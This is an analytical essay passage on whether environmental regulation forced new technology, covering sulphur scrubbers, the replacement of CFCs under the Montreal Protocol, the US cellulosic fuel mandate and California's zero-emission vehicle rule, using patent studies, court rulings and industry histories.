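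Popp tested this possibility by repeating the analysis on the assumption that patents take much longer to spread, and the older patents still had almost no effect. However, his regressions used a predicted stock of knowledge rather than the actual one. For the 1990s, he calculated it from permit prices, coal prices and a time trend. This measure could pick up anything that improved steadily during the decade, including utilities' growing interest in equipment that manufacturers could already supply. The trading programme probably affected utilities' purchases more than engineers' technical knowledge.

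Scrubber patents were somewhat less common after 1990 than before. Popp cites an estimate that scrubbers provided about 45% of the emission cuts in 1995, while switching fuels, mainly to low-sulphur coal, provided the rest. Railway deregulation had made that coal cheaper to transport. Many utilities, when free to choose how to cut emissions, again chose a method that already existed.

### Invention and development in the scrubber

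The basic wet scrubber had already been developed when the EPA set its 1971 standard. Section 111 almost guaranteed this, because the EPA could not lawfully have based the standard on a method that nobody had made work. Johnson dates commercially viable scrubbers with removal rates around 90% to about 1980. If that is right, it took nearly a decade to make an "adequately demonstrated" system perform well enough for general use.

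Most of that work developed an existing process. Better control of the slurry, tougher materials and specialist operators made it reliable, and running costs fell largely through experience in using it. Some of the new techniques for preventing scale may have been inventions, but they improved a process that already removed sulphur dioxide. The rules were essential because a scrubber costs a utility money and produces little that it can sell. Without a legal limit, few American plants would have run one long enough to learn how to make it reliable.

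The surge in patents is evidence that engineers solved many new problems, but it does not show that they found a new way to remove sulphur. In a separate study of nitrogen oxide controls, Popp found that inventors patented in response to their own country's rules even when foreign inventors had already done much work on the same technology. American patents also drew on the earlier foreign ones. Some of the scrubber patents probably adapted earlier foreign technology in the same way, given how long the British plants had been running.

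Dry scrubbing is a better example of an invention induced by regulation. The most common version sprays a fine mist of lime into the hot gas, where the water evaporates and leaves a dry powder for collection. It removes 80–90% of the sulphur dioxide and costs considerably less than a wet system. Engineers developed it mainly after the 1979 standard created a market for it. But federal researchers had been studying dry absorbents since 1957, and other industries already used spray dryers to make powders, so even this invention was mostly a new combination of existing techniques.

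## Replacing CFCs: known molecules, new processes and new ways of working

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that industry used for decades in spray cans, refrigerators, plastic foam and electronics factories. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs could destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that shields people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, and in 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production. Lee and colleagues call the development of substitutes one of the "most often-cited success stories" of technology forcing.

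Industry replaced CFCs in several ways, some much newer than others. Aerosol makers mostly switched to products that already existed. Refrigerant makers took a molecule that chemists had known for decades and learned how to manufacture and use it. Electronics companies changed how they cleaned circuit boards, or stopped cleaning them.

### One family of chemicals, four uses

CFCs are unusually stable. They don't burn or corrode metal, and they are not toxic in ordinary use. According to Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, an economic study of how the treaty affected research, chemists designed them to replace dangerous refrigerants, and companies first sold them in 1928. Other industries then found uses for the same properties:

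| Use | What the CFC did | What a replacement had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Aerosols | Kept the can under pressure and pushed out the contents | Produce a fine spray |
| Refrigeration and air conditioning | Absorbed heat as it evaporated and released it as it condensed | Repeat the cycle for years without damaging the machine |
| Foam | Formed bubbles in liquid plastic, and slowed heat loss in insulation | Expand at the right temperature and, for insulation, conduct little heat |
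| Electronics cleaning | Dissolved residue from soldering, then evaporated | Remove the residue or make it harmless |

No single chemical was likely to replace CFCs in all their uses. A good refrigerant boils far below room temperature, so it can't serve as a liquid for washing circuit boards. A flammable gas may be acceptable in a can of hairspray but dangerous in a large building's cooling system. Mack McFarland, an atmospheric scientist at DuPont, the largest CFC producer, wrote that the phase-out would require "a variety of new chemicals and technologies" (McFarland (1992), in *Investigations of the environmental acceptability of fluorocarbon alternatives to chlorofluorocarbons*). The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) likewise collected separate papers on flexible foam, food packaging, circuit boards, dry cleaning, aerosols and alternative fluorocarbons.

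### Spray cans

Companies began to abandon CFC aerosols before the government required it. In *There's Money in the Air*, a history of DuPont's CFC policy, Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) report that the consumer products company Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs. Other large companies followed, and the federal ban came in 1978. Time magazine later explained that manufacturers switched to propellants such as butane, the fuel in cigarette lighters. Some sold pump sprays or roll-on deodorants.

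*Using Regulation to Change the Market for Innovation* (Ashford, Ayers and Stone, 1985) credits the ban with two innovations. American Cyanamid, a chemical company that did not make CFCs, developed a carbon dioxide propellant. Companies outside the chemical industry developed a pump that cost less than CFC propellants. The paper calls the propellant an incremental innovation and the pump a radical one.

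Dugoua, by contrast, counts pumps among the cheap substitutes that already existed, and says that the switch did not require much research. This seems closer to the truth. Ashford and his co-authors cite only a 1981 magazine article for both innovations. A hand-operated spray was not a new idea in the 1970s, although the particular design may have been new. They also say that when the government proposed the ban, there was substantial doubt about whether it was technically feasible, which is hard to reconcile with Johnson Wax's announcement.

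Lee and colleagues attribute the same two innovations to the 1978 ban and the Montreal Protocol together. The Protocol can't have caused either, since Ashford and colleagues had described both by 1985. The aerosol ban mostly spread existing methods and didn't address the more difficult uses.

### When producers stopped and restarted research

By the late 1970s, DuPont's scientists had identified several possible replacements for CFCs in other uses, but all were too toxic or too expensive. Wider regulation was still a serious threat. According to a 1981 article in the magazine *Regulation*, the EPA had paid for a study of the economic effects of broad controls and by mid-1980 was considering "more far-reaching action". That year the agency proposed to extend its controls beyond aerosols, and DuPont helped to organise a trade association to resist.

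The threat of regulation soon faded. The Reagan administration, which opposed new regulation, took office in 1981, and National Academy of Sciences reports in 1982 and 1983 lowered estimates of eventual ozone loss from 10% or more to 2–4%. Dugoua, following Edward Parson's 2003 history of ozone policy, says that manufacturers stopped research on substitutes around 1981. They expected the new chemicals to cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and saw little sign of a rule that would make anyone buy them. DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, later wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

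DuPont gave a more scientific reason for its caution in a 1986 position statement. The theory predicted that ozone would decline slowly, and world production of CFCs had stayed below its 1974 peak through 1983, so DuPont had reasoned that there was time to wait for better evidence. That may explain why the company opposed regulation, but it explains less well why DuPont stopped looking for substitutes it might need later.

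In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, the "ozone hole". By the following summer EPA officials said that only an immediate 85% cut in production would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. Joe Steed, an environmental manager in DuPont's CFC division, believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first. In September 1986 DuPont announced that it would support international limits. Joseph Glas, who ran the division, wrote in the company's statement that it had "reviewed and updated" its earlier work on substitutes and would share its assessment with the EPA and customers (Glas).

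DuPont went further in March 1988, when it announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. The announcement came within a week of an international scientific panel's report that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere. DuPont's executives said they had acted on the science and had not discussed the financial effects. Maxwell and Briscoe point out that the executives also knew the findings would bring forward the deadlines.

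The calculation in the first section was about a company trying to avoid a penalty. DuPont was in a different position because it could sell the solution. Suppose research costs C and succeeds with probability p, and governments restrict CFCs with probability q. A successful substitute then earns M if they do and nothing if they don't. The research is worth funding only if

C < p × q × M.

If C = 100, p = 0.5 and M = 800, DuPont should do the research when it thinks the chance of regulation is above 25% and stop when it thinks it is lower. Its decision can change several times as its estimate of that chance changes, even if the chemistry stays the same.

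This is roughly what happened. The scientific evidence and the political threat grew and faded together, so we can't use timing to fully separate their effects. But stronger evidence alone did not give customers a reason to pay several times more for a refrigerant.

### HFC-134a: a known molecule that nobody sold

The chlorine in CFCs is what destroys ozone. In the simplest version of the reaction, a chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone, gives it up to another oxygen atom, and is then free to start again:

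Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Chemists could therefore look for a similar molecule with less chlorine or none. They could also add hydrogen, which makes a molecule more likely to break down before it reaches the ozone layer. Replacing one of the two chlorine atoms in CFC-12 (CCl₂F₂) with hydrogen gives HCFC-22 (CHClF₂), and replacing both gives HFC-32 (CH₂F₂). Too much hydrogen makes the molecule flammable, so there were few good candidates.

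Most of these candidates were already known. Dugoua traces patents on the two families, HCFCs and HFCs, to the 1930s, and calls the compounds "new-to-the-industry", not "new-to-the-world". Manufacturers already produced HCFC-22 on a large scale. HFC-134a (CF₃CH₂F) was the leading replacement for CFC-12 in refrigerators and car air conditioners, because it contains no chlorine and has a similar vapour pressure. Industry had "long" considered it a potential substitute, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Taking Steps to Protect Endangered Ozone* (1988). But nobody had a commercial process for making it.

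Manufacturers could make CFC-12 fairly simply by reacting carbon tetrachloride with hydrogen fluoride. One route to HFC-134a starts with trichloroethylene, an industrial solvent, and needs two stages:

C₂HCl₃ + 3HF → CF₃CH₂Cl + 2HCl

CF₃CH₂Cl + HF → CF₃CH₂F + HCl

The second reaction is the difficult one, because the last chlorine atom is hard to replace. Chemical engineers needed high temperatures and a catalyst that would keep working at those temperatures.

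Companies also had to change the compressor oil. The refrigerant carries some of this oil around the system and has to return it, or the compressor will wear out. The mineral oils in existing machines mixed well with CFC-12 but not with HFC-134a, so companies developed synthetic oils. This fits Dugoua's patent data, in which lubricants were one of the categories that became important in patents on CFC substitutes only after 1987.

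Finally, producers needed to know whether the new chemicals were safe. They shared the cost of animal toxicity tests, some of which took years. They also organised a review of how the compounds would behave in the atmosphere, including how they would break down and affect ozone and global warming. The review appeared in AFEAS's *Scientific Assessment of Stratospheric Ozone* (1989).

In March 1988 company officials said alternatives for the main uses, especially refrigeration, were at least five years away (Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*). That September DuPont said it would start commercial production of HFC-134a in 1990. By the end of 1989 its researchers had filed 20 patents on HFC refrigerants, and it sold its first HFC products in 1991, according to ACHR News' *Still Developing Environmentally Safer Refrigerants*. In The Scientist's *Atmospheric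 Chemistry*, Ford chemist Tim Wallington put the total investment in HFC-134a at around a billion dollars.

In 1987, HFC-134a was at about the second step, laboratory demonstration, on the maturity scale used for the other cases. The catalytic converter and the scrubber were further along when governments began to require them. But chemists could predict from the molecule's physical properties that it would work as a refrigerant. They didn't know how much it would cost to make, how long machines using it would last, or whether it was safe. HFC-134a later proved to be a strong greenhouse gas, and in 2016 governments amended the Montreal Protocol to reduce HFCs as well.

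### Electronics companies stop using the solvent

Electronics manufacturers solder components to circuit boards using flux, a substance that cleans the metal so that the solder sticks. Flux can leave a residue that corrodes the board or interferes with the circuit. The industry washed this residue off with CFC-113, a liquid solvent.

DuPont hoped to sell these customers another solvent that they could use in the same equipment. But many of them didn't wait for it. An environmental manager at a large electronics company told Maxwell and Briscoe that "the writing was on the wall", and that the company preferred to move at its own pace. Manufacturers used three main methods:

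- They washed the boards with water, often with a flux that dissolved in it, and then dried them.
- They used terpenes, oily compounds found in citrus peel and pine resin, to dissolve the residue.
- They used "no-clean" soldering, in which a milder flux leaves so little residue that nobody has to remove it.

Some of the work came from outside the CFC industry. The Scientist's *Can Chemists Save The World From Chemists?* describes a team at Petroferm, a small company in Florida, that was developing a new cleaning solvent. The team's leader had previously worked mostly on problems for the petroleum business.

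Lecture slides from TU Delft (2010) quote the industry's position in 1988 as "There is no alternative". The companies then exchanged research through the Industry Cooperative for Ozone Layer Protection. They could probably be open with each other because they competed to sell electronics, not cleaning methods. The slides also report that Ford saved $18 million a year by giving up CFCs, but had to set up special teams to convince its engineers.

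Ford's experience supports Porter and van der Linde's argument that companies overlook profitable improvements. The savings are also part of the case against calling this technology forcing. TU Delft's *Innovation by Disaster* argues that regulation coincided with consumer demand and clear cost advantages, so it only steered companies towards changes that suited them anyway. That fairly describes some of the electronics industry, but Ford's engineers would not have needed so much persuading if the advantages had been clear in advance. The argument also doesn't fit HFC refrigerants, which cost more than the CFCs they replaced.

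No-clean soldering is the best candidate for induced invention among the CFC replacements, because it changed the process instead of replacing one chemical with another. It is unclear, though, how much of it was new. Washing with water was not new, and some of the milder fluxes may have existed before anyone had a reason to prefer them.

### Testing the treaty's effect with patents

Dugoua's study is the most direct test of whether the Montreal Protocol caused innovation. She listed 14 molecules that experts had identified as promising substitutes and searched American patents for all their names, finding 3,270 patents that mentioned at least one. For comparison she used hazardous air pollutants, industrial chemicals such as benzene that have nothing to do with ozone. The basic model, leaving out some control variables, was

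patents for molecule m in year t = molecule effect + year effect + β × (1 if m is a CFC substitute and t is after 1987)

The coefficient β measures how much more patenting rose on the substitutes than on the other chemicals. Dugoua estimated it at about 21 patents per molecule per year between 1988 and 1992, an increase of almost 400% over the pre-treaty average of 5.4.

That figure probably overstates the number of separate inventions, because about 40% of the patents named more than one substitute and the model counted them more than once. Dugoua's second method counted each patent once. She compared the total with patent counts for a weighted mix of other chemicals, chosen because their counts had followed a similar path before 1985. This gave 84 extra patents a year, an increase of about 135%.

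The increase became statistically significant in 1989, two years after the treaty. Patents on HFC-134a rose from about one a year to about 30. Most of the companies involved had never patented anything on the substitutes before, but those that had still obtained 57% of the patents after 1987.

The study can't fully separate the treaty's effect from that of scientific discoveries made around the same time. The scientific report that persuaded DuPont to abandon CFCs appeared only six months after the signing, well before the rise in patents became significant. To check whether consumers were responsible for the rise, Dugoua identified six substitutes with only industrial uses, such as large chillers and precision cleaning, and found that patents rose sharply for almost all of them too.

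A patent that mentions HFC-134a may cover a lubricant, a manufacturing process or an asthma inhaler, so the counts mostly measure development. They also miss some of the newest work, because a patent on washing circuit boards with water, or on making boards that don't need washing, need not mention any of the 14 molecules.

### Were the substitutes already within reach?

Many people believe that the Montreal Protocol succeeded because industry already had the substitutes. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote in 2007 that American manufacturers "had already initiated a transition to safe CFC-alternatives". In 1986, some European producers suspected that DuPont had changed its position because of a secret breakthrough. The economist Scott Barrett argued more generally in 1994 that countries join large environmental agreements only when compliance is cheap, in which case they would have done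 most of what the agreement requires without it.

Maxwell and Briscoe's history supports part of this. CFCs had become a low-profit business because the loss of the American aerosol market had left producers with too many factories. Regulation could create a more profitable business in substitutes. Producers expected these to sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs, and only a few large companies would be able to make them. Customers could tolerate the increase because the refrigerant was a small part of the price of their products. If a $500 refrigerator contained $1 worth of CFC, a tenfold price increase would add $9, or less than 2%.

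Dugoua replies that expecting to develop a product is different from having one. If companies had been hiding finished inventions, they would have rushed to patent them as soon as the treaty created a market. Her monthly counts show that patenting instead rose gradually, including at DuPont and Allied, the two most active companies. She also follows Parson in arguing that secrets were hard to keep, because a producer had to test its chemicals with customers and several competitors were working on the same ones.

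This is good evidence against a secret breakthrough, but it doesn't rule out a head start. In the weeks after the signing, DuPont and Allied applied for some patents that other inventors later cited heavily. In the debate before the treaty, DuPont wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the EPA wanted 10. DuPont's timetable suggests that its substitutes were far from finished, although the company may also have wanted to keep selling CFCs for longer.

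Both accounts are therefore partly right. Producers knew which molecules to work on and had told governments that they could probably develop substitutes within about five years. But they had stopped most of that work when they thought nobody would have to buy the substitutes. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) describes chemical companies first opposing binding controls and later helping them succeed, as one would expect if the controls were creating a market for the companies' substitutes.

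### Panels and targets that tightened

The Montreal Protocol did not ban CFCs in 1987. Its first target was modest, and governments tightened it twice within five years:

| Agreement | Main requirement for CFCs in developed countries |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze production and consumption, then cut them by 50% by 1998 |
| London, 1990 | End production by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | End production by 1996 |

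The first cuts were relatively easy. Countries that still allowed CFC aerosols could switch propellants, and many users could recycle CFCs or waste less. HCFC-22 could replace CFCs in some products straight away, and American regulators approved it for fast-food packaging in 1988. Cutting CFC use in refrigeration and air conditioning was much harder.

Dugoua explains the later targets with a model in which each round of cuts makes the next one cheaper. Suppose the first half of the cuts costs 20 per tonne and the second half 100, and governments think a tonne is worth 60. They will agree to cut only half. If the prospect of further limits leads companies to develop methods that reduce the second cost to 40, governments will agree to a complete phase-out in the next round. The first agreement has to be binding, or companies have no reason to do the research. The Protocol restricted trade in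 CFCs with countries that did not join, so a company could not easily avoid the limits by moving production to one of those countries.

The treaty also gave governments a regular way to find out what had become possible. Article 6 required them to reassess the limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that, with advice from expert panels. The technical panel had separate committees for refrigeration, foams, solvents and aerosols. Many members came from companies that used CFCs, so they could report on methods they had tried in their own factories. Governments could then tighten the schedule for an already controlled chemical without every country having to ratify a new treaty.

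CFC regulation combined technology forcing with technology following. Companies had to begin before they had all the answers, but governments set each stricter target after seeing more evidence that industry could meet it. The Clean Air Act of 1970, by contrast, started with a very demanding limit that the government then postponed. In slides for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Parson recommends "staged, adaptive processes" when several technologies might succeed.

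Tighter rules hurt companies that had invested early in substitutes. DuPont had planned to meet up to 40% of future demand for CFCs with HCFCs, which still contain some chlorine. Environmental groups wanted to restrict HCFCs too, and DuPont warned that even the possibility of regulation would discourage investment in them. Congress nevertheless limited HCFCs in 1990 and provided for an eventual ban on HCFC-22.

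The Protocol also allowed exemptions where no adequate replacement was ready. Asthma inhalers were the most important example. A new propellant had to deliver the right dose of medicine to the lungs and pass medical tests, so manufacturers kept using CFCs for years after the 1996 deadline while they developed versions with HFC-134a.

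## Cellulosic fuel and zero-emission cars: mandates that outran their technology

Under the Montreal Protocol, governments tightened each limit after seeing evidence that industry could meet it. Two American programmes instead set rising quotas years in advance for products that hardly anyone was selling. In 2007 Congress required oil refiners to buy motor fuel made from straw, wood and other tough plant material. In 1990 California required large carmakers to sell cars with no exhaust emissions.

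Industry missed both schedules badly. Refiners still have very little liquid cellulosic fuel to buy. Electric cars eventually arrived, and in 2021 they and plug-in hybrids together passed the 10% share of new car sales that California had wanted by 2003.

### Why straw is harder to ferment than maize

Most American ethanol comes from maize starch, a chain of glucose units that the plant stores as food. Enzymes split the chain easily, and yeast ferments the glucose:

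(C₆H₁₀O₅)ₙ + nH₂O → nC₆H₁₂O₆

C₆H₁₂O₆ → 2C₂H₅OH + 2CO₂

Cellulose, the main material in plant cell walls, is also a chain of glucose, and the same two equations apply to it. But its glucose units link at a different angle, so the chains lie straight and pack into stiff fibres that enzymes can hardly get into. Hemicellulose, which contains several other sugars, and lignin, which makes wood hard, surround the fibres.

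A producer therefore has to open up the material with steam or acid before adding enzymes, which may then need days to work. Ordinary brewer's yeast can't ferment xylose, one of the main sugars in hemicellulose, so the producer must also use a modified microbe or accept a lower yield. Harsh treatment exposes more cellulose, but it destroys some of the sugar and leaves compounds that poison the yeast, while gentle treatment means buying more enzyme.

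Scientists could already make ethanol from wood and straw in 2007. Chemists had been breaking down wood with acid since the nineteenth century, and American companies made some ethanol from sawmill waste around the time of the First World War. The Canadian company Iogen had been using enzymes to make ethanol from straw at a demonstration plant since 2004. On the maturity scale used for the other cases, the method had reached the third step, a prototype tested in real conditions. But nobody was producing the fuel on a commercial scale, as the D.C. Circuit noted in *American Petroleum Institute v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013), the main case about the requirement.

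At a good yield of 80 gallons of ethanol per dry ton of plant material, the 100 million gallons that Congress wanted in 2010 would take 1.25 million tons, and the 16 billion gallons it wanted in 2022 would take 200 million tons. Straw is bulky, rots when wet and arrives from the field full of grit, whereas laboratory researchers can work with small, clean samples.

### Required and actual volumes

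The table gives volumes in millions of gallons. The last column is rounded and counts fuel for which producers registered credits with the EPA.

| Year | Target in the 2007 law | EPA's final requirement | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 100 | 5 | 0 |
| 2011 | 250 | 6.6 | 0 |
| 2012 | 500 | 8.7, which the court struck down | 0.02 |
| 2013 | 1,000 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2014 | 1,750 | 33 | 33 |
| 2015 | 3,000 | 123 | 140 |
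| 2016 | 4,250 | 230 | 190 |
| 2017 | 5,500 | 311 | 250 |
| 2018 | 7,000 | 288 | 310 |
| 2019 | 8,500 | 418 | 410 |
| 2020 | 10,500 | 510 | 510 |
| 2021 | 13,500 | 560 | 560 |
| 2022 | 16,000 | 630 | 670 |

The EPA settled the requirements for 2013, 2014, 2020 and 2021 after each year was over, when it already knew the output, so the exact matches in those years don't show good forecasting.

Even in 2022, cellulosic fuel output was only about 4% of the target in the law, and almost none of it was the liquid fuel Congress had expected. The shortfall also affected the wider programme, because Congress had meant cellulosic fuel to supply most of the country's "advanced" biofuel, a category that also includes sugarcane ethanol and biodiesel. The Congressional Research Service (2022) reports that the EPA's 2022 requirement for the whole category was about 27% of the figure in the law.

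### A requirement that followed output

Congress knew that the industry might not be ready, so it included a waiver. Each November, the EPA had to project how much cellulosic fuel companies would make the next year, based on an estimate from the Energy Information Administration. If the projection was below the target, the EPA had to lower the requirement to the projected amount.

When the EPA used the waiver, it also had to sell credits that refiners could buy instead of the fuel. The law tied the price to g, the wholesale price of a gallon of petrol in dollars. Before an adjustment for inflation, a credit cost

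max(0.25, 3.00 − g)

With petrol at $2, a credit cost $1. A refiner then had little reason to pay over $1 a gallon more for cellulosic fuel than for other advanced biofuel. The credits protected refiners from very high prices, but they also limited what a successful producer could earn.

The EPA's first projections for cellulosic fuel were too high. It expected 5 million gallons in 2010 and 6.6 million in 2011, but companies registered none in either year. For 2012 it projected 8.65 million gallons, while the Energy Information Administration projected 6.9 million. The estimates differed mainly because the Energy Information Administration assumed that a new commercial plant would run at a quarter of its capacity in its first year, while the EPA relied on the start-up dates that the plants' owners gave.

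The American Petroleum Institute, which represents oil companies, challenged the 2012 figure. The EPA had said it wanted a number high enough to help the industry grow. In January 2013 the D.C. Circuit held that the law did not allow this, because a "projected volume" meant a prediction of what would happen, and the EPA had not taken "neutral aim at accuracy". The court accepted that the EPA had to get information from producers and could depart from the other agency's estimate, but not to promote the fuel.

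The EPA argued that the programme was meant to force technology. The court replied that earlier cases did let an agency base a standard on future technology if it identified the major steps still needed and gave plausible reasons for thinking the industry could complete them in time. This test is looser than the "adequately demonstrated" test for power stations. But in those earlier cases the government had put pressure on the industry that had the expertise. The court summed up the EPA's message to cellulosic fuel producers as "If you fail, we'll fine your customers." Those customers were the refiners, who faced the pressure even though the producers had the expertise and stood to profit.

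The court exaggerated the contrast a little. Carmakers also depended on suppliers for catalysts, and some oil companies had invested in cellulosic fuel, as Shell did in Iogen. But a refiner that helped an ethanol producer was helping to replace its own petrol, whereas catalysts allowed carmakers to keep selling cars.

After the ruling, the requirement was closer to following technology than forcing it. The EPA estimated what producers would make and required refiners to buy that amount or pay for credits. The law's targets kept rising but had little practical effect. The EPA's deep cut to the 2010 target had triggered a separate power to "reset" later targets, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)*, the agency did not use that power until it set the volumes for 2020 to 2022.

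### Biogas fills the gap

Output rose from under 1 million gallons in 2013 to 33 million in 2014, mainly because the EPA changed what counted. In July 2014 it decided that natural gas from landfills, sewage works and farm waste could qualify as cellulosic fuel if it powered vehicles. Bacteria make this gas when they digest plant material without oxygen:

C₆H₁₀O₅ + H₂O → 3CH₄ + 3CO₂

Bacteria in landfills break down cellulose slowly, and operators had been collecting the resulting methane since the 1970s. For the gas to count towards the requirement, they had to clean it, get it to the pipeline network and find a buyer with gas-powered lorries or buses.

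The EPA had a reasonable legal argument, since the 2007 law defined the fuel by its raw material and did not require it to be liquid. But the decision let existing technology meet a requirement that Congress had written to create a new industry. The Coalition for Renewable Natural Gas, a trade group, claimed in a statement published in Biofuels Digest's *EPA releases renewable fuel volumes* that renewable natural gas consistently supplied more than 95% of the fuel used to meet the cellulosic target. The group had an interest in making that claim, but the figure is plausible given how little fuel the ethanol plants made.

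The law set no volumes after 2022, so the EPA now chooses them. In 2023 it set cellulosic targets of 0.84 billion gallons for that year, 1.09 billion for 2024 and 1.38 billion for 2025 (AgriNews, 2023). These targets look like a recovery only if biogas counts as the technology Congress wanted.

### What went wrong with cellulosic ethanol

Three large cellulosic ethanol plants opened in 2014 and 2015. The ethanol company POET and its Dutch partner DSM built one in Iowa that could make 20 million gallons a year, and the Spanish company Abengoa built a 25-million-gallon plant in Kansas. DuPont, the former CFC producer, opened a 30-million-gallon plant in Iowa. Abengoa's plant closed within about two years, as the company ran into financial trouble. DuPont closed its plant in 2017 and sold it to Verbio, a German company that converted it to make gas from crop waste. POET and DSM stopped regular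 production in 2019.

The Congressional Research Service attributes the industry's shortfall to problems with technology and finance and to uncertain policy. The companies often stressed policy. POET and DSM blamed the EPA when they stopped, and the complaint was partly fair, because the agency had issued its 2014 and 2015 requirements very late and investors could not be sure what credits would be worth.

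But the plants' output suggests that scale-up was a larger problem than weak demand. These three plants had capacity for 75 million gallons a year, yet all American producers of cellulosic ethanol together made roughly 10 million in their best years. Grit wore out machinery, and wet or uneven bales clogged the equipment that prepared the straw. If weak demand had been the main obstacle, we would expect plants that worked well but couldn't sell their fuel. The waiver did not take away a working plant's market, because the EPA's projection would have risen to cover that plant's output.

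High costs made those problems harder to survive. Each plant cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the price of oil fell by about half in late 2014, as the plants were opening. Owners might have spent several more years fixing them if the fuel had been valuable, but without a subsidy, ethanol from straw sells for the same price as ethanol from maize because it is the same chemical.

### California's bet on a better battery

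California's rule began with less preparation. In 1990, the California Air Resources Board, which regulates the state's air pollution, was writing a large package of exhaust limits. An internal staff report had concluded that battery cars were not very promising, because lead-acid batteries cost too much and gave too little range. Early drafts of the package did not require battery cars.

In January 1990 General Motors unveiled the Impact, an electric two-seater that it said could travel 124 miles on a charge. *The origin of California's zero emission vehicle mandate* (Collantes and Sperling, 2008), which draws on public records and about 50 interviews, reports that board officials drove the car and were extremely impressed. Don Drachand, who ran the board's vehicle emissions division, already believed that the state would eventually need cars with no emissions, and he and his staff added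 a requirement for them late in the process. Although Sperling joined the board in 2007, he and Collantes openly say that its analysis was weak.

The rule the board adopted that September required zero-emission vehicles to make up 2% of each large carmaker's sales of cars and lighter trucks from 1998, 5% from 2001 and 10% from 2003. State law required the board to be neutral between technologies, so the rule did not mention batteries. A company could trade credits with others or pay $5,000 for each car it failed to supply. The board would review the requirement every two years.

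McConnell and Leard (2021), in *Pushing New Technology into the Market*, write that the policy was technology forcing because nobody had yet produced such vehicles. In fact electric cars had been fairly common in American cities around 1900. What was missing was a battery that could compete with petrol. A rough calculation shows the problem. Suppose a car uses 150 watt-hours per kilometre, so a range of 200 kilometres takes 30 kilowatt-hours:

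| Battery | Watt-hours per kilogram | Weight of a 30 kWh battery |
|---|---|---|
| Lead-acid, 1990 | 35 | 860 kg |
| Nickel-metal hydride, mid-1990s | 70 | 430 kg |
| Good modern lithium-ion cells | 250 | 120 kg |

The table flatters the older batteries, since a heavier car needs more energy to travel the same distance.

Board staff knew that lead-acid batteries would not be good enough. Collantes and Sperling report that the staff expected massive improvements in other types of battery, driven by the electronics industry and by the rule itself. The staff estimated that an electric car would cost $1,350 more than a petrol one, or $3,500 at most, and assumed that savings on maintenance would roughly cover the cost of new batteries. Andrew Wortman, a board member with industry experience, warned that owners would have to spend $3,000 to $4,000 on batteries every 15 months. No member seconded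 his motion to remove the requirement.

### A rule that companies expected to change

Carmakers opposed the requirement only mildly at first because it would not apply for eight years and the rest of the package was more urgent. Senior managers at General Motors expected to negotiate the percentages down later, and the biennial reviews were one of the concessions that reduced the company's opposition. The board may have needed those concessions to pass the rule, but they also gave companies a reason to doubt that it would stay as written.

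The fine was also fairly small. Spread over all the cars a company sold, $5,000 for each missing electric car came to $100 a car under the 2% requirement and $500 under the 10% requirement. In terms of the first section's calculation, the fine limits what a company can save by inventing a better battery. A company that expected to lose $10,000 on every electric car would do better to pay the fine, unless it worried about its reputation or a stricter rule later.

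*Public Policy, Industrial Innovation, and the Zero-Emission Vehicle* (Eisler 2021) follows the Ovonic Battery Company, a small American business that had improved nickel-metal hydride batteries for consumer electronics. In 1992 the company received the first grant from a research consortium that the Department of Energy had set up in response to California's rule. In a 1994 test, an Impact electric car with Ovonic batteries ran for more than 200 miles on one charge.

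The prototype batteries cost around $6,000 per kilowatt-hour, or $180,000 for a 30-kilowatt-hour set. The consortium's goal was $150 per kilowatt-hour. By mid-1995, General Motors doubted that the first production batteries could reach even $500, or $15,000 a car. The batteries also performed badly in hot weather and lost charge when parked. The cells were connected in series, so one weak cell could disable the whole set, and manufacturers needed much more consistent quality than for ordinary car batteries.

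Eisler argues that General Motors also used its partnership with Ovonic to control the technology, and built a small number of expensive cars partly to show regulators that battery cars were impractical. His evidence comes largely from the papers of Stanford Ovshinsky, who founded Ovonic, and Robert Stempel, who joined Ovshinsky's parent company after losing his job as head of General Motors. Both men had reasons to resent General Motors. Its executives may well have wanted to undermine the rule, but the engineering problems Eisler describes would have made the 1998 deadline very difficult even for a company that wanted to meet it.

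### Retreats and partial credits

An expert panel told the board in 1995 that advanced batteries would not be ready in quantity by 1998. The board then began a long series of changes:

| Year | Change |
|---|---|
| 1996 | The board drops the requirements for 1998–2002 but keeps 10% for 2003. Carmakers agree to build 1,800 zero-emission cars in 1998–2000 |
| 1998 | Hybrids and very clean petrol cars can earn partial credits |
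| 2001 | The board divides the 10% into 2% zero-emission cars, 2% hybrids and similar cars, and 6% very clean petrol cars |
| 2002 | A federal judge blocks the 2001 version for 2003 and 2004 models |
| 2003 | The board restarts the requirement from 2005 and offers a second way to comply, based on fuel cells |
| 2012 | The board tightens the rule for the first time, with requirements that rise from 2018 to 2025 |

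Partial credits let the board keep the 10% figure while requiring far fewer electric cars. A petrol car earned credit if it met the strictest exhaust limits and had an emissions warranty for 15 years or 150,000 miles. So after 2001 a carmaker could meet more than half of the requirement with a refined version of the three-way catalyst system. Hybrids with more powerful electric motors earned more credit. The 2002 injunction arose because the board had tied some of this credit to fuel economy, which carmakers argued only the federal government could regulate.

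The fuel-cell option was a worse guess than the original one because the board moved from one immature technology to another that was further from the market. A fuel cell makes electricity from hydrogen. According to the California Air Resources Board's *2003 Zero Emission Vehicle Program Changes* (2004), carmakers could use hybrids for the rest of their obligation if they jointly built 250 fuel-cell cars by 2008, 2,500 in 2009–11, 25,000 in 2012–14 and 50,000 in 2015–17. Later changes reduced these targets, and manufacturers never came close to them.

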